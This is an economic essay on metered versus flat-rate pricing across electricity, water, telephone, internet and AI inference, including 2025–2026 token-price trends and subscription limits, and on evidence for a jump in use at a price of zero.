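Telephone networks also have mostly fixed costs, yet telephone companies came to sell unlimited calls. Electricity differs in how much customers could use if extra use were free, and in what that use costs. Calls take up the caller's time, but a heater can run unattended. One 1.5-kilowatt heater left on for a month uses 1,080 kWh, which would cost $213 at the July 2026 price. Wholesale bandwidth for the average American home's entire internet use costs less than a dollar a month.

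If electricity were unmetered, many households would heat with it, most of them on the same cold evenings. Utilities would have to build plants and lines for those hours even if the fuel were free. Nuclear power lowers fuel costs but raises the cost of capacity, so it would not have made unlimited electricity affordable.

Until 2000, long-distance telephone companies had a similar floor under their costs because they paid access charges for each minute. Regulators had created those charges and could cut them by changing a rule, but they could not cut the cost of coal or generating capacity that way.

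### Water by the building

Strauss was right that some Americans had unmetered water. New York City did not require water meters until 1985, and charged many buildings by their size and the number of taps and other fixtures. Much like Edison's charge per bulb, this did not discourage waste, since a dripping tap cost the owner nothing extra. The city introduced the requirement to save water, and it angered building owners.

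Each unit of water costs money to supply. A thousand litres weigh a tonne, and lifting a tonne by 100 metres takes at least 0.27 kWh, about 5 cents' worth of electricity at the 2026 household price. The supplier must also treat the water, and usually treat it again as sewage. Where water flows downhill from reservoirs, as most of New York's does, pumping costs little. But once a city uses everything its reservoirs can reliably supply, further growth requires new ones. Mains must also be large enough to meet demand on the hottest day of summer.

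Whether a meter is worth installing depends on how much water it saves and what that water costs to supply. Suppose a town starts charging customers the marginal cost, c, for each unit, and each household then uses Δq fewer units a year. The water they give up was worth something to them, between nothing and c per unit, or c/2 on average if demand falls in a straight line as the price rises. If m is the yearly cost of the meter, the town as a whole gains when

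c × Δq / 2 > m

If a meter leads a household to use 30 fewer cubic metres of water a year, and each costs $2 to supply, the town saves $60. Subtracting the $30 of value the household loses by using less leaves a gain of $30, which would justify a meter that costs $20 a year. At 50 cents a cubic metre, the gain is only $7.50, and the town does better with a flat fee. For home internet, even if a meter halved the average American household's traffic, the saving in wholesale bandwidth minus the value lost to users would be about 15 cents a month.

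Reported falls in water use after metering range from 20 to 50 per cent, but the upper end is probably too high for most households. Some studies compare homes that chose a meter with homes that did not, and people who expect to use little water have the most reason to choose one. Meters also reveal leaks, and repairing them cuts use even if people's habits stay the same. Southern Water, a company in south-east England, avoided the self-selection problem by making meters compulsory. It installed them in several hundred thousand homes between 2010 and 2015, and use fell by roughly a sixth. That is close to the 19 per cent fall in minutes of local calling in GTE's telephone trial in Illinois.

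Many people still pay nothing extra for another litre of water. In 2024, 126.5 million of the 132.7 million occupied homes in the United States paid for electricity, but only 92.2 million paid for water and sewer service, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *History and the Census*. Some of the other households have their own wells, and many rent from landlords who pay the bill and recover it through the rent. A single meter for an apartment building gives the owner a reason to fix leaks but gives tenants little reason to use less.

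### Free power at midday

Parts of Australia are now a partial exception to per-unit charging for electricity. Australia's solar panels burn no fuel and produce plenty of power around noon on sunny days. Since July 2026, electricity retailers in New South Wales, South Australia and south-east Queensland with more than 1,000 customers have had to offer households a plan with three free hours in the middle of every day. According to *The Solar Sharer Offer (SSO)*, on the government's comparison site Energy Made Easy, the first 24 kWh in the free period cost nothing, and that is about as much as a household of five uses in a whole day. Customers pay a fixed daily charge and an off-peak rate for anything above 24 kWh in the free period.

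A retailer can give away power at noon only if its customers have smart meters, which record when they use electricity as well as how much. Edison, by contrast, could offer a flat fee in 1882 without any meter.

Retailers recover the cost of the free hours by charging 1 to 4 Australian cents more per kWh at other times, according to Energy Innovation Toolkit's *Solar Sharer Offer*. A household that used 16 kWh a day, all outside the free period, would therefore pay $58 to $234 more a year. Households that can move some of their use to noon, such as laundry or car charging, do much better. *Solar sharers* (2026), by IEEFA, a research group that works on the shift to cleaner energy, puts their possible saving at hundreds or thousands of dollars a year. The state of Victoria introduced a similar plan on 1 October, amid "fresh warnings of drawbacks" (Vorrath, 2026, *Another state launches Solar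 Sharer offer*).

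## AI inference

OpenAI began selling access to its GPT-3 model by the token in June 2020. The price of a given level of model ability has since fallen faster than any price in the earlier cases. The average price that buyers pay has fallen more slowly, and in 2025 and 2026 several sellers tightened the usage limits in their subscriptions.

### Three ways to pay

A developer's program sends text to a model over the internet, and the seller counts the tokens that go in each direction. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) lists four kinds of metered token. Input tokens are the text the customer sends, and output tokens are the text the model writes. Reasoning tokens are intermediate steps that some models work through before answering. Cached tokens are input the seller has kept from an earlier request, so the model does not have to process it again.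 Output typically costs three times as much as input because the model writes one token at a time.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 went on general sale in July 2026 and came in three sizes. The launch prices below come from software developer Simon Willison's blog, and the later prices from Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026).

| Model | Input and output at launch, per million tokens | From 30 July 2026 |
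|---|---|---|
| Sol (most capable) | $5 and $30 | unchanged |
| Terra | $2.50 and $15 | $2 and $12 |
| Luna (cheapest) | $1 and $6 | $0.20 and $1.20 |

Storing input in the cache cost 1.25 times the normal input price, and each later use of it cost a tenth of that price.

Caching matters most for agents, programs that call a model repeatedly to finish a task. An agent usually sends its instructions, files and earlier results back to the model at every step. OpenRouter is a marketplace through which developers reach models from many companies. Its *State of AI 2026* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the average request from an agent on the marketplace carried 86,200 tokens, 24 times as many as a request from a person, and that 99 per cent of agents' tokens were input.

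At Sol's prices, a request of that size costs about 45 cents if none of the input is cached and 12 cents if 90% is. Agents' conversations averaged 112 turns. If each turn were one such request, an average conversation would cost $51 without caching and $13 with it. With caching, the same conversation on Luna would cost just over 50 cents after the price cut.

Subscriptions are the second way to pay. Google, for example, charges $19.99 or $99.99 a month for access to its more capable models. These plans include a usage allowance, which sellers tend to state as a share of a weekly or five-hour limit rather than a number of tokens.

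The third way is to charge the user nothing. ChatGPT opened to the public for free on 30 November 2022, about two and a half years after OpenAI first sold access by the token. None of the earlier services that began with a meter became unmetered so quickly. But consumers had never paid for a chatbot by the token, so there is no earlier level of metered use to compare with. Employees often pay nothing either, because their company pays for the tokens.

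### The price of a fixed score

The list prices of successive models are a poor measure of how fast AI is getting cheaper, because the newer model is usually better. Researchers instead track price at fixed capability. They choose a test and a score, and at each date they look for the cheapest model that reaches that score.

Epoch AI, a research group, did this for six tests. One of them, GPQA Diamond, consists of doctoral-level science questions. GPT-4 got 33 per cent of them right in March 2023, and the table shows the models that later matched that score at a new low price. Each price is an average of the input and output prices, weighted three to one towards input.

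| Date | Cheapest model with at least GPT-4's score | Price per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | $37.50 |
| November 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo | $15.00 |
| February 2024 | Mistral Large | $6.00 |
| March 2024 | Claude 3 Haiku | $0.50 |
| May 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Flash | $0.13 |
| December 2024 | Phi 4 | $0.12 |

Epoch AI fitted a trend line to these prices and found that they fell 40-fold a year, halving about every ten weeks. That is faster than the 27-fold a year between the first and last prices, because the line starts above GPT-4's actual price and ends below Phi 4's. Almost all of the decline came in the first 14 months, and the price hardly changed in the last seven.

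Prices fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the test and score. The fastest rate is for matching GPT-4o on the same science questions, and it rests on four models released within seven months. Over those months the price dropped from $7.50 to 12 cents, or about 60-fold. The 900-fold rate is that pace extended to a full year. Epoch AI notes that the fastest declines were the most recent and may not last. Its data end in February 2025.

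Price per token can also mislead, because some newer models use many more tokens to reach an answer. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) therefore calculates the cost of a whole test by multiplying the tokens each model used by their price. It covers April 2024 to November 2025 and includes far more models per test than Epoch AI did, with 93 on GPQA Diamond. Among models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and cost, the cost of a given score fell 5-fold to 10-fold a year. Across all models, it fell almost half as fast. The estimate for programming tasks is much less certain because it is based on 19 models.

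The cost of reaching a given score on GPQA Diamond fell fastest for the highest range of scores, at 31-fold a year, compared with 1.7-fold for the lowest range. Gundlach and colleagues attribute about a threefold yearly fall to better algorithms, after removing the effects of cheaper hardware and stronger competition among sellers. But the cost of running the best model on these tests rose between 3-fold and 18-fold a year, because the best models became larger and wrote longer chains of reasoning. In an extreme case from another test, OpenAI spent about $3,000 per puzzle to run its o3 model at a high setting.

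*Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, by Du (2026), finds much slower declines. Du sorted 60 list prices from 2020 to 2026 into three tiers and fitted a separate trend to each. The next table compares those trends with the other estimates, all converted to yearly declines.

| Source | What the price buys | Yearly decline | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | A million tokens at a fixed score | 89–99.9% | 1–4 months |
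| Demirer and colleagues | A million tokens from a model of GPT-4's class | 97% | 2 months |
| Gundlach and colleagues | A whole test at a fixed score | 80–90% | 4–5 months |
| Du, economy tier | A million input tokens | 47% | 13 months |
| Du, middle tier | A million input tokens | 36% | 19 months |
| Du, flagship tier | A million input tokens | 18% | 43 months |

Du's tiers track what sellers charge for each class of product. An ability that first appears in an expensive model soon turns up in a cheap one, and the trend within a tier misses that fall in price. Du also reports that the price of input fell 600-fold, from $60 for GPT-3 in 2020 to 10 cents for a better model in February 2025. That is a decline of about 75 per cent a year, faster than in any of the three tiers.

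The flagship estimate is too weak to rely on. It uses 12 prices, and the trend explains only 3 per cent of the variation in them. Du defines the tiers by price, so a top model that became cheap would drop out of the flagship tier, leaving only expensive ones. Du also applies the tiers inconsistently, giving GPT-4, at $30, as an example of both the flagship and the middle tier.

Other evidence also suggests that the prices of top models have not fallen steadily. Anthropic launched Fable 5 at $50 per million output tokens, double the price of Opus 5, and the price of Google's flagship rose from $1.50 to $12 over four generations, according to Tunguz's *There's not enough AI*. Willison reported that Google also planned to double the prices of two Gemini 4 models on 1 December 2026. Small models became cheaper. GPT-6 Luna cost 10 cents for input and 50 cents for output, a tenth and a twelfth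 of GPT-5.6 Luna's launch prices in July.

### What buyers actually pay

Ramp, an American company whose software handles other firms' spending, calculates an effective price by dividing its customers' AI bills by the tokens they bought. *The latest 'crack in the thesis' for the trillion-dollar AI boom* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that this price fell from a peak of $1.15 per million tokens in March 2026 to 68 cents in September. At that rate, 41 per cent in six months, the price would halve about every eight months, though measuring from the peak exaggerates the trend. By early November the price had fallen another 21 per cent in a single month, according to *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*, by Ramp's chief economist (Kharazian, 2026).

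Prices fell at different rates in other panels of buyers. The data company YipitData found that they fell only 6 per cent between January and May 2026 in a group that includes large companies buying through cloud providers. On OpenRouter, the average price fell 84 per cent between early January and late November.

In 2025 the gap between the average price and the price at fixed capability was even greater. Demirer and colleagues found that the price of a GPT-4-class model had fallen about 1,000-fold in two years, yet the average input price on OpenRouter stayed near $1 per million tokens throughout 2025. Buyers mostly moved to better models instead of taking the saving, and sellers tended to introduce those models at about the price of the old ones. For instance, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 4 Sonnet cost nearly the same.

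The effective price depends on several things besides list prices, including which models customers choose. Kharazian told Roytburg that the drop in 2026 came partly from price cuts and partly from customers moving to cheaper models, as companies set defaults that steered employees away from the most capable ones. The most capable models' share of use fell from about 53 per cent in early August to 45 per cent by September. Since 1 August, the effective price had fallen 38 per cent to 48 cents for OpenAI and 22 per cent to 90 cents for Anthropic.

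The average price also depends on the kind of work. Suppose a company buys 100 million tokens a month for its programmers at $1 per million, then adds a customer-service chatbot that uses 300 million tokens a month from a small model at 10 cents per million. The average price drops from $1 to 32.5 cents per million, use quadruples and the monthly bill rises from $100 to $130, although no seller has changed a price. Something similar happened among Ramp's customers, where customer service grew from 0.8 per cent of the spending that Ramp could assign to a department in June to 13.3 per cent in October.

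Caching has a similar effect. In early January 2026, agents on OpenRouter paid $1.00 per million tokens and people paid 82 cents. By the week of 9 November, agents paid 12 cents and people paid 41 cents. An uncached input token cost buyers nearly eight times as much as a cached one, and agents resend so much text that most of their input can be cached. Agents had also moved towards cheap open-weight models, which anyone can download. These models' share of OpenRouter's tokens rose from 31 per cent in the first week of December 2025 to 78 per cent in the week of 23 November 2026.

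List prices on OpenRouter hardly moved overall in November. overfeed.news' *OpenRouter in November 2026* (2026) recorded the daily prices of 374 paid models and counted 129 cuts and 123 rises, while 83 per cent of the models kept the same price all month. Any large fall in the platform's average price that month must therefore have come mainly from a change in what customers bought.

Sellers' costs also explain little of the fall that autumn. Rental prices for the Nvidia chips that run AI models rose between 4 and 11 per cent in November, depending on the chip, according to EconoTimes' *Paid AI Model Use Climbed 79% as Average Prices Fell in November* (2026). Better software can lower the cost per token even when chips cost more to rent. OpenAI says that one set of improvements cut its cost of serving GPT-5.6 by 20 per cent and that another made the model more than 15 per cent more efficient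 at producing tokens. Those gains account for only part of the 80 per cent cut to Luna's price. Axios also points to pressure from cheap Chinese models.

### More tokens, similar bills

OpenRouter processed 5.4 trillion tokens in the first week of December 2025 and 250 trillion, about 46 times as many, in the last full week of November 2026. Agents accounted for 79 per cent of the tokens in November, up from 19 per cent a year earlier, but only 21 per cent of requests and 54 per cent of spending.

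Paid token use on OpenRouter grew 52-fold between early January and late November 2026, while spending on those tokens grew 8.4-fold. Spending has lagged well behind token use since early October. EconoTimes' *OpenRouter Paid Token Use Rose 44-Fold as Average Prices Fell* (2026) reports that token use rose 39 per cent in the four weeks to mid-November while spending stayed flat.

Most businesses still spend very little on AI. In October 2026 the median firm among Ramp's customers spent $16.32 per employee, while the median firm in the top 1 per cent spent $10,200. The top 1 per cent account for about 80 per cent of what Ramp's customers pay OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) reports that the company's median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, or about $50,000 over a month of 21 working days. OpenAI's own cost is lower than the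 list price, so the figure is a better measure of how much work its models did than of what the company spent.

The widely quoted figures for November 2026 come from the first of the two EconoTimes articles, which reports that paid use rose 79 per cent from October, the average price fell 39 per cent and spending rose 8 per cent. The article names no source and appeared on 26 November, before the month was over. EconoTimes' later piece on OpenRouter links to it as earlier reporting but does not say that the two use the same data. The figures are similar in kind to OpenRouter's, but OpenRouter's 39 per cent rise in tokens covers different weeks.

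The price elasticity that these numbers imply is

ln(1.79) / ln(1 / 0.61) = 0.58 / 0.49 ≈ 1.2

An elasticity of 1.2 suggests that a price cut raises total spending slightly, since an elasticity of 1 would leave spending unchanged. But the calculation attributes all the growth in use to price, and many other things changed too. If use would have grown by 30 per cent that month at constant prices, the elasticity drops to about 0.65. Growth of that size is plausible, because OpenRouter's tokens grew by nearly 40 per cent a month on average over the year, although falling prices caused some of that increase.

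A deeper problem is that the average price depends on what people buy. The company with the new chatbot would also have a measured elasticity of 1.2, even though it never responded to a price change. This method gives an elasticity above 1 whenever spending rises while the average price falls, whatever the reason.

The published estimates vary for the same reasons. The table lists them, and the elasticities in its last four rows are calculated from the reported changes.

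| Source | Comparison | Elasticity |
|---|---|---|
| Demirer and colleagues | Daily price differences between sellers of the same model, 2025 | just above 1 |
| EconoTimes, from OpenRouter | Platform average, second quarter of 2026 | 5.5 |
| EconoTimes, from OpenRouter | Platform average, third quarter of 2026 | 1.6 |
| EconoTimes, from OpenRouter | Platform average, fourth quarter to 16 November | 1.2 |
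| OpenRouter | Platform average, early January to late November 2026 | 2.2 |
| Kharazian | Ramp's customers, one month in autumn 2026 | 1.1 |
| OpenRouter | 90 per cent off GPT-5.6 Luna, summer 2026 | 1.1 |
| OpenRouter | 60 per cent off GPT-5.6 Terra, summer 2026 | 1.9 |

Demirer and colleagues have the most carefully designed study. Many companies host the same open-weight model and change their prices often, so the researchers could compare how much customers used the model as its price changed from day to day. They conclude that in the short run cheaper tokens are unlikely to raise total spending much. Their estimate probably overstates how much the whole market responds to lower prices, because a customer who switches to a cheaper host adds to that host's sales without using more AI. It may understate the long-run response, because building new products around cheaper tokens takes time.

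The discounts of summer 2026 came closer to an experiment. From 27 July to 14 August OpenRouter sold Terra and Luna at half price, and OpenAI cut its own prices three days into the offer. Daily use rose 5.6-fold for Terra and 13.8-fold for Luna, according to OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox*, while use of Sol, which had no discount until 17 August, rose only 1.1-fold. Terra and Luna's combined share of tokens on the platform rose from 0.7 to 7.8 per cent. Most of that gain came from rivals, which lost 5.3 percentage points, and another 1.9 points came from other OpenAI models. The discounts therefore show that customers switch readily between models, but they are weak evidence of how much more AI people would use if all of it got cheaper. Both models were also less than three weeks old when the offer began, so their use would probably have grown anyway.

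Even so, large price gaps can last. Tunguz (2025) noted that open-weight models held only 22 to 25 per cent of OpenRouter's tokens for most of 2025, although they cost a tenth to a hundredth as much as closed models. He called this "weak price elasticity". A year later, open-weight models accounted for most of the tokens, but closed-model companies still received nearly three-quarters of the money.

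### Allowances since 2025

Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, was one of the first popular subscriptions to tie its allowance to token prices. In June 2025 it replaced the 500 monthly requests in its $20 plan with $20 of model use, priced at the model companies' rates. Some customers ran out far sooner than they expected, and in July the company apologised and offered refunds for unexpected charges.

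Anthropic added weekly limits to Claude's paid plans on 28 August 2025, on top of a limit that reset every five hours. It expected fewer than 5 per cent of subscribers to notice, and said that one customer on a $200 plan had used tens of thousands of dollars' worth of the model. WorldNet and AT&T had also described their limits as a measure against a small minority.

GitHub, the Microsoft company where programmers store and share code, went further with its coding assistant, Copilot. Subscribers used to receive a monthly allowance of "premium requests", and a quick question counted the same as a coding session of several hours. Subscribers who ran out could keep working with a cheaper model. GitHub (2026) announced that from 1 June 2026 subscribers would instead receive credits to spend on tokens at list prices. The option to continue with a cheaper model ended the same day.

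GitHub explained that Copilot had become an agent that could work through a whole code base, that the company had absorbed much of the rising cost, and that the old arrangement was "no longer sustainable". Monthly fees did not change, but the $10 plan came with $10 of credits and the $39 plan with $39, so subscribers no longer got more metered use than the same money would buy by the token. At Sol's prices, $10 covers about 85 agent requests of the average size on OpenRouter with most of the input cached, which is less than one average agent conversation. Customers could buy more credits, or set a budget and stop when they reached it.

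GitHub kept code completions unmetered. These short suggestions, which appear as a programmer types, were still included in every plan and used no credits. Each one is small, and a person can accept only a limited number in a day. Companies could also pool their employees' credits, so that heavy users could draw on credits that light users left unused.

Google restricted which models its subscribers could use instead of charging them by the token. *Google is now emailing Gemini subscribers about a change* (Sharma, 2026) reports that subscribers to AI Plus, Google's cheapest paid plan, could no longer choose the more capable Pro models from 13 November 2026, a date first set at 9 October. To keep them, subscribers had to move to the $19.99 plan, which cost about four times as much. Google also planned to limit free users to its smaller models. This resembles a mobile company slowing down its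 heavy users, because the service is still nominally unlimited but the customer gets a cheaper version of it.

At the end of November, OpenAI merged ChatGPT's separate allowances for ordinary conversations and for Codex, its coding agent, into a single allowance for Plus, Pro and Business subscribers. TechRadar's *'I'm already down 25% in seven minutes!'*, published on 1 December, reports that the company also revised how it counts use of GPT-6.2, so that subscribers could reach their limit up to 40 per cent faster. At that rate, an allowance covers about 29 per cent less work. An OpenAI employee had called the earlier calculation a "billing mistake". One subscriber used a quarter of a five-hour allowance in seven minutes, a pace that would exhaust it in under half an hour. Subscribers complained that they had no clear way to see how much of a task a token would cover.

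Some limits loosened over the same period. In October 2026 Anthropic removed the five-hour cap for verified subscribers to its $200 plan, which it renamed Ultra, according to EconoTimes' *Claude Drops Five-Hour Cap for Verified Ultra Subscribers* (2026). The price and weekly allowance stayed the same, so the change only let customers use their allowance in longer bursts. Anthropic said the remaining cap on newer accounts was meant to stop fraud and abuse. GitHub gave existing business customers extra credits from June to August, worth up to $70 a month per employee on a $39 plan, and promised to loosen some temporary limits once the new billing took effect.

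Meanwhile, per-token prices for ordinary models mostly fell. OpenAI cut the prices of Luna by 80 per cent and Terra by 20 per cent three weeks after they went on sale, and Anthropic announced price cuts in August. Subscription allowances tightened even as tokens got cheaper. GitHub's explanation suggests that use was growing faster than unit costs were falling, as happened with mobile data in 2010.

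OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, told investors in September 2026 that she would like business customers to pay only for completed work, not for tokens. That would still be a metered price, like the payroll bureaus' charge for each pay cheque, but the seller would pay instead of the customer when a job took more tokens than expected.

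## Did use jump at a threshold?

People use a service more when an extra unit costs them nothing. In the cases with usable figures, the increase ranges from about a fifth to more than fourfold. Most of that increase looks like an ordinary response to a lower price, with at most a small extra jump at zero. There is little evidence that use jumps when a falling price reaches some particular level above zero.

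### What would count as a jump

Suppose people talk for 80 minutes a day at 2 cents a minute and 90 minutes at 1 cent. If they talk for about 100 minutes when calls are free, zero is one more step down the same slope. If they talk for 130 minutes, about 30 of those come from a threshold effect at zero. Written as a formula, where D(p) is use at price p, the effect is

z = D(0) − D(p), as p shrinks towards zero

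Measuring z requires data on use at a price of zero and at least two small positive prices, but most of the historical switches involved only one positive price. AOL stopped charging its members $2.95 for each extra hour, and their use would have risen even without a special effect at zero.

Evidence for a critical price above zero would be percentage growth in use that speeds up as the price crosses some level, preferably the same level in several places that reached it in different years. A graph of use that looks flat for a long time and then steep is not enough, because steady percentage growth produces the same shape. A service that starts with 1,000 users and grows by 40 per cent a year has 29,000 after ten years and 837,000 after twenty.

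### Small prices at Berkeley

The Internet Demand Experiment (INDEX), run at the University of California, Berkeley, in the late 1990s, charged prices close to zero. In one phase, 56 participants had a free week, then paid for every megabyte (MB) for six weeks at prices the researchers varied between 0.1 and 20 cents. Odlyzko obtained the raw data and averaged them in one-cent steps.

Participants downloaded an average of 193 MB in the free week, 143 MB in weeks when they paid less than 1 cent per MB, and 64 MB at 1 to 2 cents. Further price increases reduced use much less. Odlyzko concludes that there is a sharp threshold at zero, and that any price above it cuts use drastically. At 2 cents, a participant could have kept downloading 200 MB a week for $4. Odlyzko finds it more plausible that people dislike being metered than that their demand curve has such an odd shape.

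However, use fell more between the lowest prices and the next step (55 per cent) than between the free week and the lowest prices (26 per cent). A smooth curve on which each extra cent cuts use by 52 per cent runs from 193 MB at zero to 64 MB at 1.5 cents, and it predicts 134 MB at half a cent, slightly less than participants downloaded. Above 2 cents, use stayed higher than this curve, which would have brought it close to nothing by 6 cents. Participants seem to have given up a large amount of casual downloading as soon as it cost a cent or two, and kept the downloads they cared about at almost any price in the experiment.

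The averages are also noisy, because each price step covers only about 14 weeks of one person's use. Odlyzko's chart shows a large rise in use between 14 and 15 cents, which must be chance. If the spread between people is as large as the average, a cautious assumption for internet traffic, the gap between 193 and 143 MB is about one standard error and the gap between 193 and 64 MB is about four. The fall in use by the time the price reaches 2 cents is therefore real, but the fall below 1 cent may not be.

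The free week always came first. Participants may have tried out a new service that week, or downloaded what they could before the charges began, and either would make free use higher than it would be over a year. Neither effect can explain the difference between the two lowest price steps, since both steps come from the paid weeks.

The INDEX team drew the opposite lesson from the trial, concluding in *Providing Internet Access* that flat fees are very inefficient because they waste resources and make light users subsidise heavy ones. The two sides disagree less about whether small charges reduce use than about whether the lost downloads were worth having.

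### Free chocolate and free doctors

Kristina Shampanier, Nina Mazar and Dan Ariely tested zero prices in experiments published in 2007. In the best known, they offered passers-by a choice between a Lindt truffle for 15 cents and a Hershey's Kiss, a much plainer chocolate, for 1 cent. About 73 per cent of buyers chose the truffle. When both prices fell by a cent, making the Kiss free, 69 per cent chose the Kiss. The truffle still cost 14 cents more, so buyers who compared only price and quality would have had no reason to switch. The researchers concluded that making a product free makes it seem better as well as cheaper.

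The experiment shows that a free option attracts people away from a paid one, but the sums were trivial and it did not test whether people use more of one service over months. *Is Zero a Special Price?* (Iizuka and Shigeoka, 2021) provides a closer test, using Japanese schoolchildren's visits to the doctor. National insurance leaves patients to pay 30 per cent of the bill, but local governments subsidise children's care. Many made it free, while others charged a fixed $2, $3 or $5 a visit or a percentage below 30. The study matched these rules in 294 municipalities to ten years of insurance claims for about 90,000 children, many of whose prices changed when a subsidy began or ended.

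When care was free, 43.9 per cent of children saw a doctor in a given month. A $2 charge lowered that share by about 3 percentage points, and charges of $3 or $5 had similar effects. Iizuka and Shigeoka fitted a line through the visit rates at positive prices, extended it to zero and found that the rate under free care was 2.1 points above it. This gap amounts to a 4.8 per cent fall in the chance of a visit, about half the effect of charging patients a tenth of the bill.

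No municipality charged between zero and $2, so the estimate depends on the shape of the curve assumed between those prices. The researchers tried several curves, and the jump remained. The children who stopped going were mostly healthy. The share of healthy children who saw a doctor three or more times in a month fell by 30 per cent, while there was no sign that sicker children stopped going altogether. The visits that disappeared were mainly those of least value, as with the casual downloads at Berkeley.

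Other studies of health care have had mixed results. *Quantifying the Zero-Price Effect in the Field* (Ching, Granlund and Sundström, 2019) found an effect at zero among Swedish patients choosing between equivalent drugs. Iizuka and Shigeoka also cite a study of insurance premiums in Colorado that found none, though its researchers thought the state's enrolment rules might be the reason. According to the University of Tokyo's *Free, but at what cost?*, Iizuka and Shigeoka cannot fully explain why zero is special and want to know whether the effect extends beyond health care.

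### Use before and after each switch

The next table lists the historical cases with some measure of use before and after a switch. The third column divides use when extra units were free by use when they were metered, so switches in either direction are comparable. A figure of 1.2 means people used 20 per cent more when the service was unmetered.

| Switch | Metered price | Unmetered use ÷ metered use | Main reason for caution |
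|---|---|---|---|
| **Metered to unmetered** | | | |
| AOL, 1996 | $2.95 an hour beyond the allowance | 2.9, or 1.5–1.8 allowing for other growth | Web was improving; busy lines held use down |
| Lexis-Nexis, 1990s | Charges for connection time and searches | 2.5 | Customers chose to switch |
| British dial-up, about 2001 | Phone charges by the minute | About 2 | Compares different customers; heavy users chose unmetered plans |
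| US mobile calls, large allowances, 1998–99 | About 36 cents a minute on average | 1.4 | Prices were falling on all plans |
| US mobile calls, unlimited, 2008 | Charges beyond an allowance | No visible rise | Few callers had been paying for extra minutes |
| US mobile data, unlimited again, 2017 | Charges beyond an allowance | No visible rise in growth | Smartphone ownership was levelling off |
| **Unmetered to metered** | | | |
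| British local calls, 1920 | 1½d a call by 1921 | 1.5 | Fall began before the charge |
| Illinois local calls, 1977–79 | 2.5 cents a call and 1 cent a minute | 1.2 | Some calls moved to party lines |
| Colorado wider-area calls, 1971 | 8 cents a minute after 60 minutes | 4.3 | Leaves out customers who gave up the service |
| INDEX, lowest prices | Under 1 cent per MB | 1.3 | Free week came first |
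| INDEX, next price step | 1–2 cents per MB | 3.0 | Free week came first |
| Southern Water homes, 2010–15 | Standard water rates | 1.2 | Meters also reveal leaks |

There are no usable figures for computer time, long-distance landline calls or stored files.

The largest ratios mostly occurred where metered prices were high, as an ordinary response to price would produce. The two American telephone trials allow a check. In Illinois, customers who paid 1 cent a minute talked for 81 per cent as many minutes as they had when calls were free. In Colorado, customers who paid 8 cents a minute, or about 12 cents in 1977 money, talked for 23 per cent as many. Both results fit a model in which calling drops by 9 per cent as soon as calls stop being free, and by a further 11 per cent with each cent added to the price per minute. Illinois customers also paid a charge for each call, and including it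 would make the initial drop smaller still. The estimate is crude because the trials covered different customers and kinds of call, but it suggests that any jump in use at a price of zero was small.

Use can also rise sharply while the price stays above zero. In 1840 Britain cut postage to a uniform penny for an ordinary letter. According to figures in Odlyzko, the number of letters rose from 75.9 million in 1839 to 168.8 million in 1840, a factor of 2.2, while revenue per letter fell by 74 per cent, which implies a price elasticity of about 0.6. Senders still paid for every letter. But part of the increase may have come from convenience, because the reform also replaced a fee that recipients had usually paid on collection with one that senders could pay by stamp.

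Heavy users tend to choose unmetered plans, but this probably inflates the ratio less for Lexis-Nexis than for British dial-up, because by 2000 the vast majority of Lexis-Nexis's larger customers seem to have moved to fixed yearly contracts. But the company had published no detailed statistics to support its figure of 2.5.

The direction of the switch may matter too. In separate work on the same Japanese children, Iizuka and Shigeoka found that raising the patient's share from zero to 30 per cent reduced visits by twice as much as lowering it from 30 per cent to zero increased them. If telephone customers behave the same way, trials that introduced metering overstate how much use will grow when a company removes metering.

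Unlimited mobile calls had no visible effect on average use because earlier plans already included allowances. Ascarza, Lambrecht and Vilcassim point out that calls within an allowance are "free" in the same sense as calls on an unlimited plan. For customers who stayed within 600 minutes a month, the marginal price had reached zero in 1998, and the unlimited plans of 2008 changed it only for the few who regularly exceeded their allowance. A jump in use may therefore not coincide with the date when a seller first advertises unlimited use.

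Metering can also discourage people who don't pay the bill themselves. The journal publisher Elsevier took part in PEAK, a trial of different pricing plans for electronic articles, which found that charging for access drastically reduced use. Odlyzko quotes an Elsevier representative who described "an inhibition on use or a concern about exceeding some budget allocation". A yearly subscription removes both problems. In a university or law firm, some of the increase in use under a flat fee may therefore come from staff no longer having to justify small purchases, which they would still have to do if the price per use were only lowered.

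The evidence supports a modest jump in use at a price of zero. The best-identified estimate is the Japanese 4.8 per cent, and the telephone trials are consistent with a jump of 0 to 9 per cent. Odlyzko makes the stronger claim that even tiny charges cut use drastically. That fits the Berkeley data, where a price of 1 to 2 cents cut downloads by two-thirds, but not Illinois, where a charge of a cent or two a minute cut calling by less than a fifth. The difference may be that a telephone call takes up the caller's time even when it is free, whereas downloading a megabyte in 1998 took no effort. The AI price cuts of 2026 don't show whether use jumps at zero, because the discounted models still cost something and drew most of their new use from rivals.

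### A critical price above zero

Marketers have long believed that sales jump when a product falls to a critical price. *What Causes Markets To Take Off?*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, describes the "magical" $500 at which the mass market was supposed to rush to buy electronic goods such as CD players. The main evidence comes from *Will It Ever Fly?* (Golder and Tellis, 1997), a study of 31 household durables. Sales of a new product typically stayed low for years and then jumped, by more than 400 per cent on average. For the 16 products launched after the Second World War, this takeoff came on average six years after launch, when the price had fallen to 63 per cent of its original level and 1.7 per cent of potential buyers owned the product. Many of the takeoffs happened near $1,000, $500 or $100.

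These sales do not fit the smooth S-shaped curve in most marketing textbooks well. On that curve, the number of owners grows fastest in percentage terms at the start and then slows, but these sales jumped fivefold after staying weak for years. Researchers had often missed the jump because they began their data at the takeoff.

The evidence that particular prices trigger takeoffs is weaker. The $1,000, $500 and $100 marks are not adjusted for inflation, and $500 in 1950 was worth about five times as much as $500 in 1990. If the same price triggered a takeoff in both years, its effect must have come from the round number rather than from what households could afford. Sellers also favor round prices, so products will often be near one when sales rise. Golder and Tellis acknowledge that price is not independent of sales in their model. Manufacturers may cut prices because they see demand growing.

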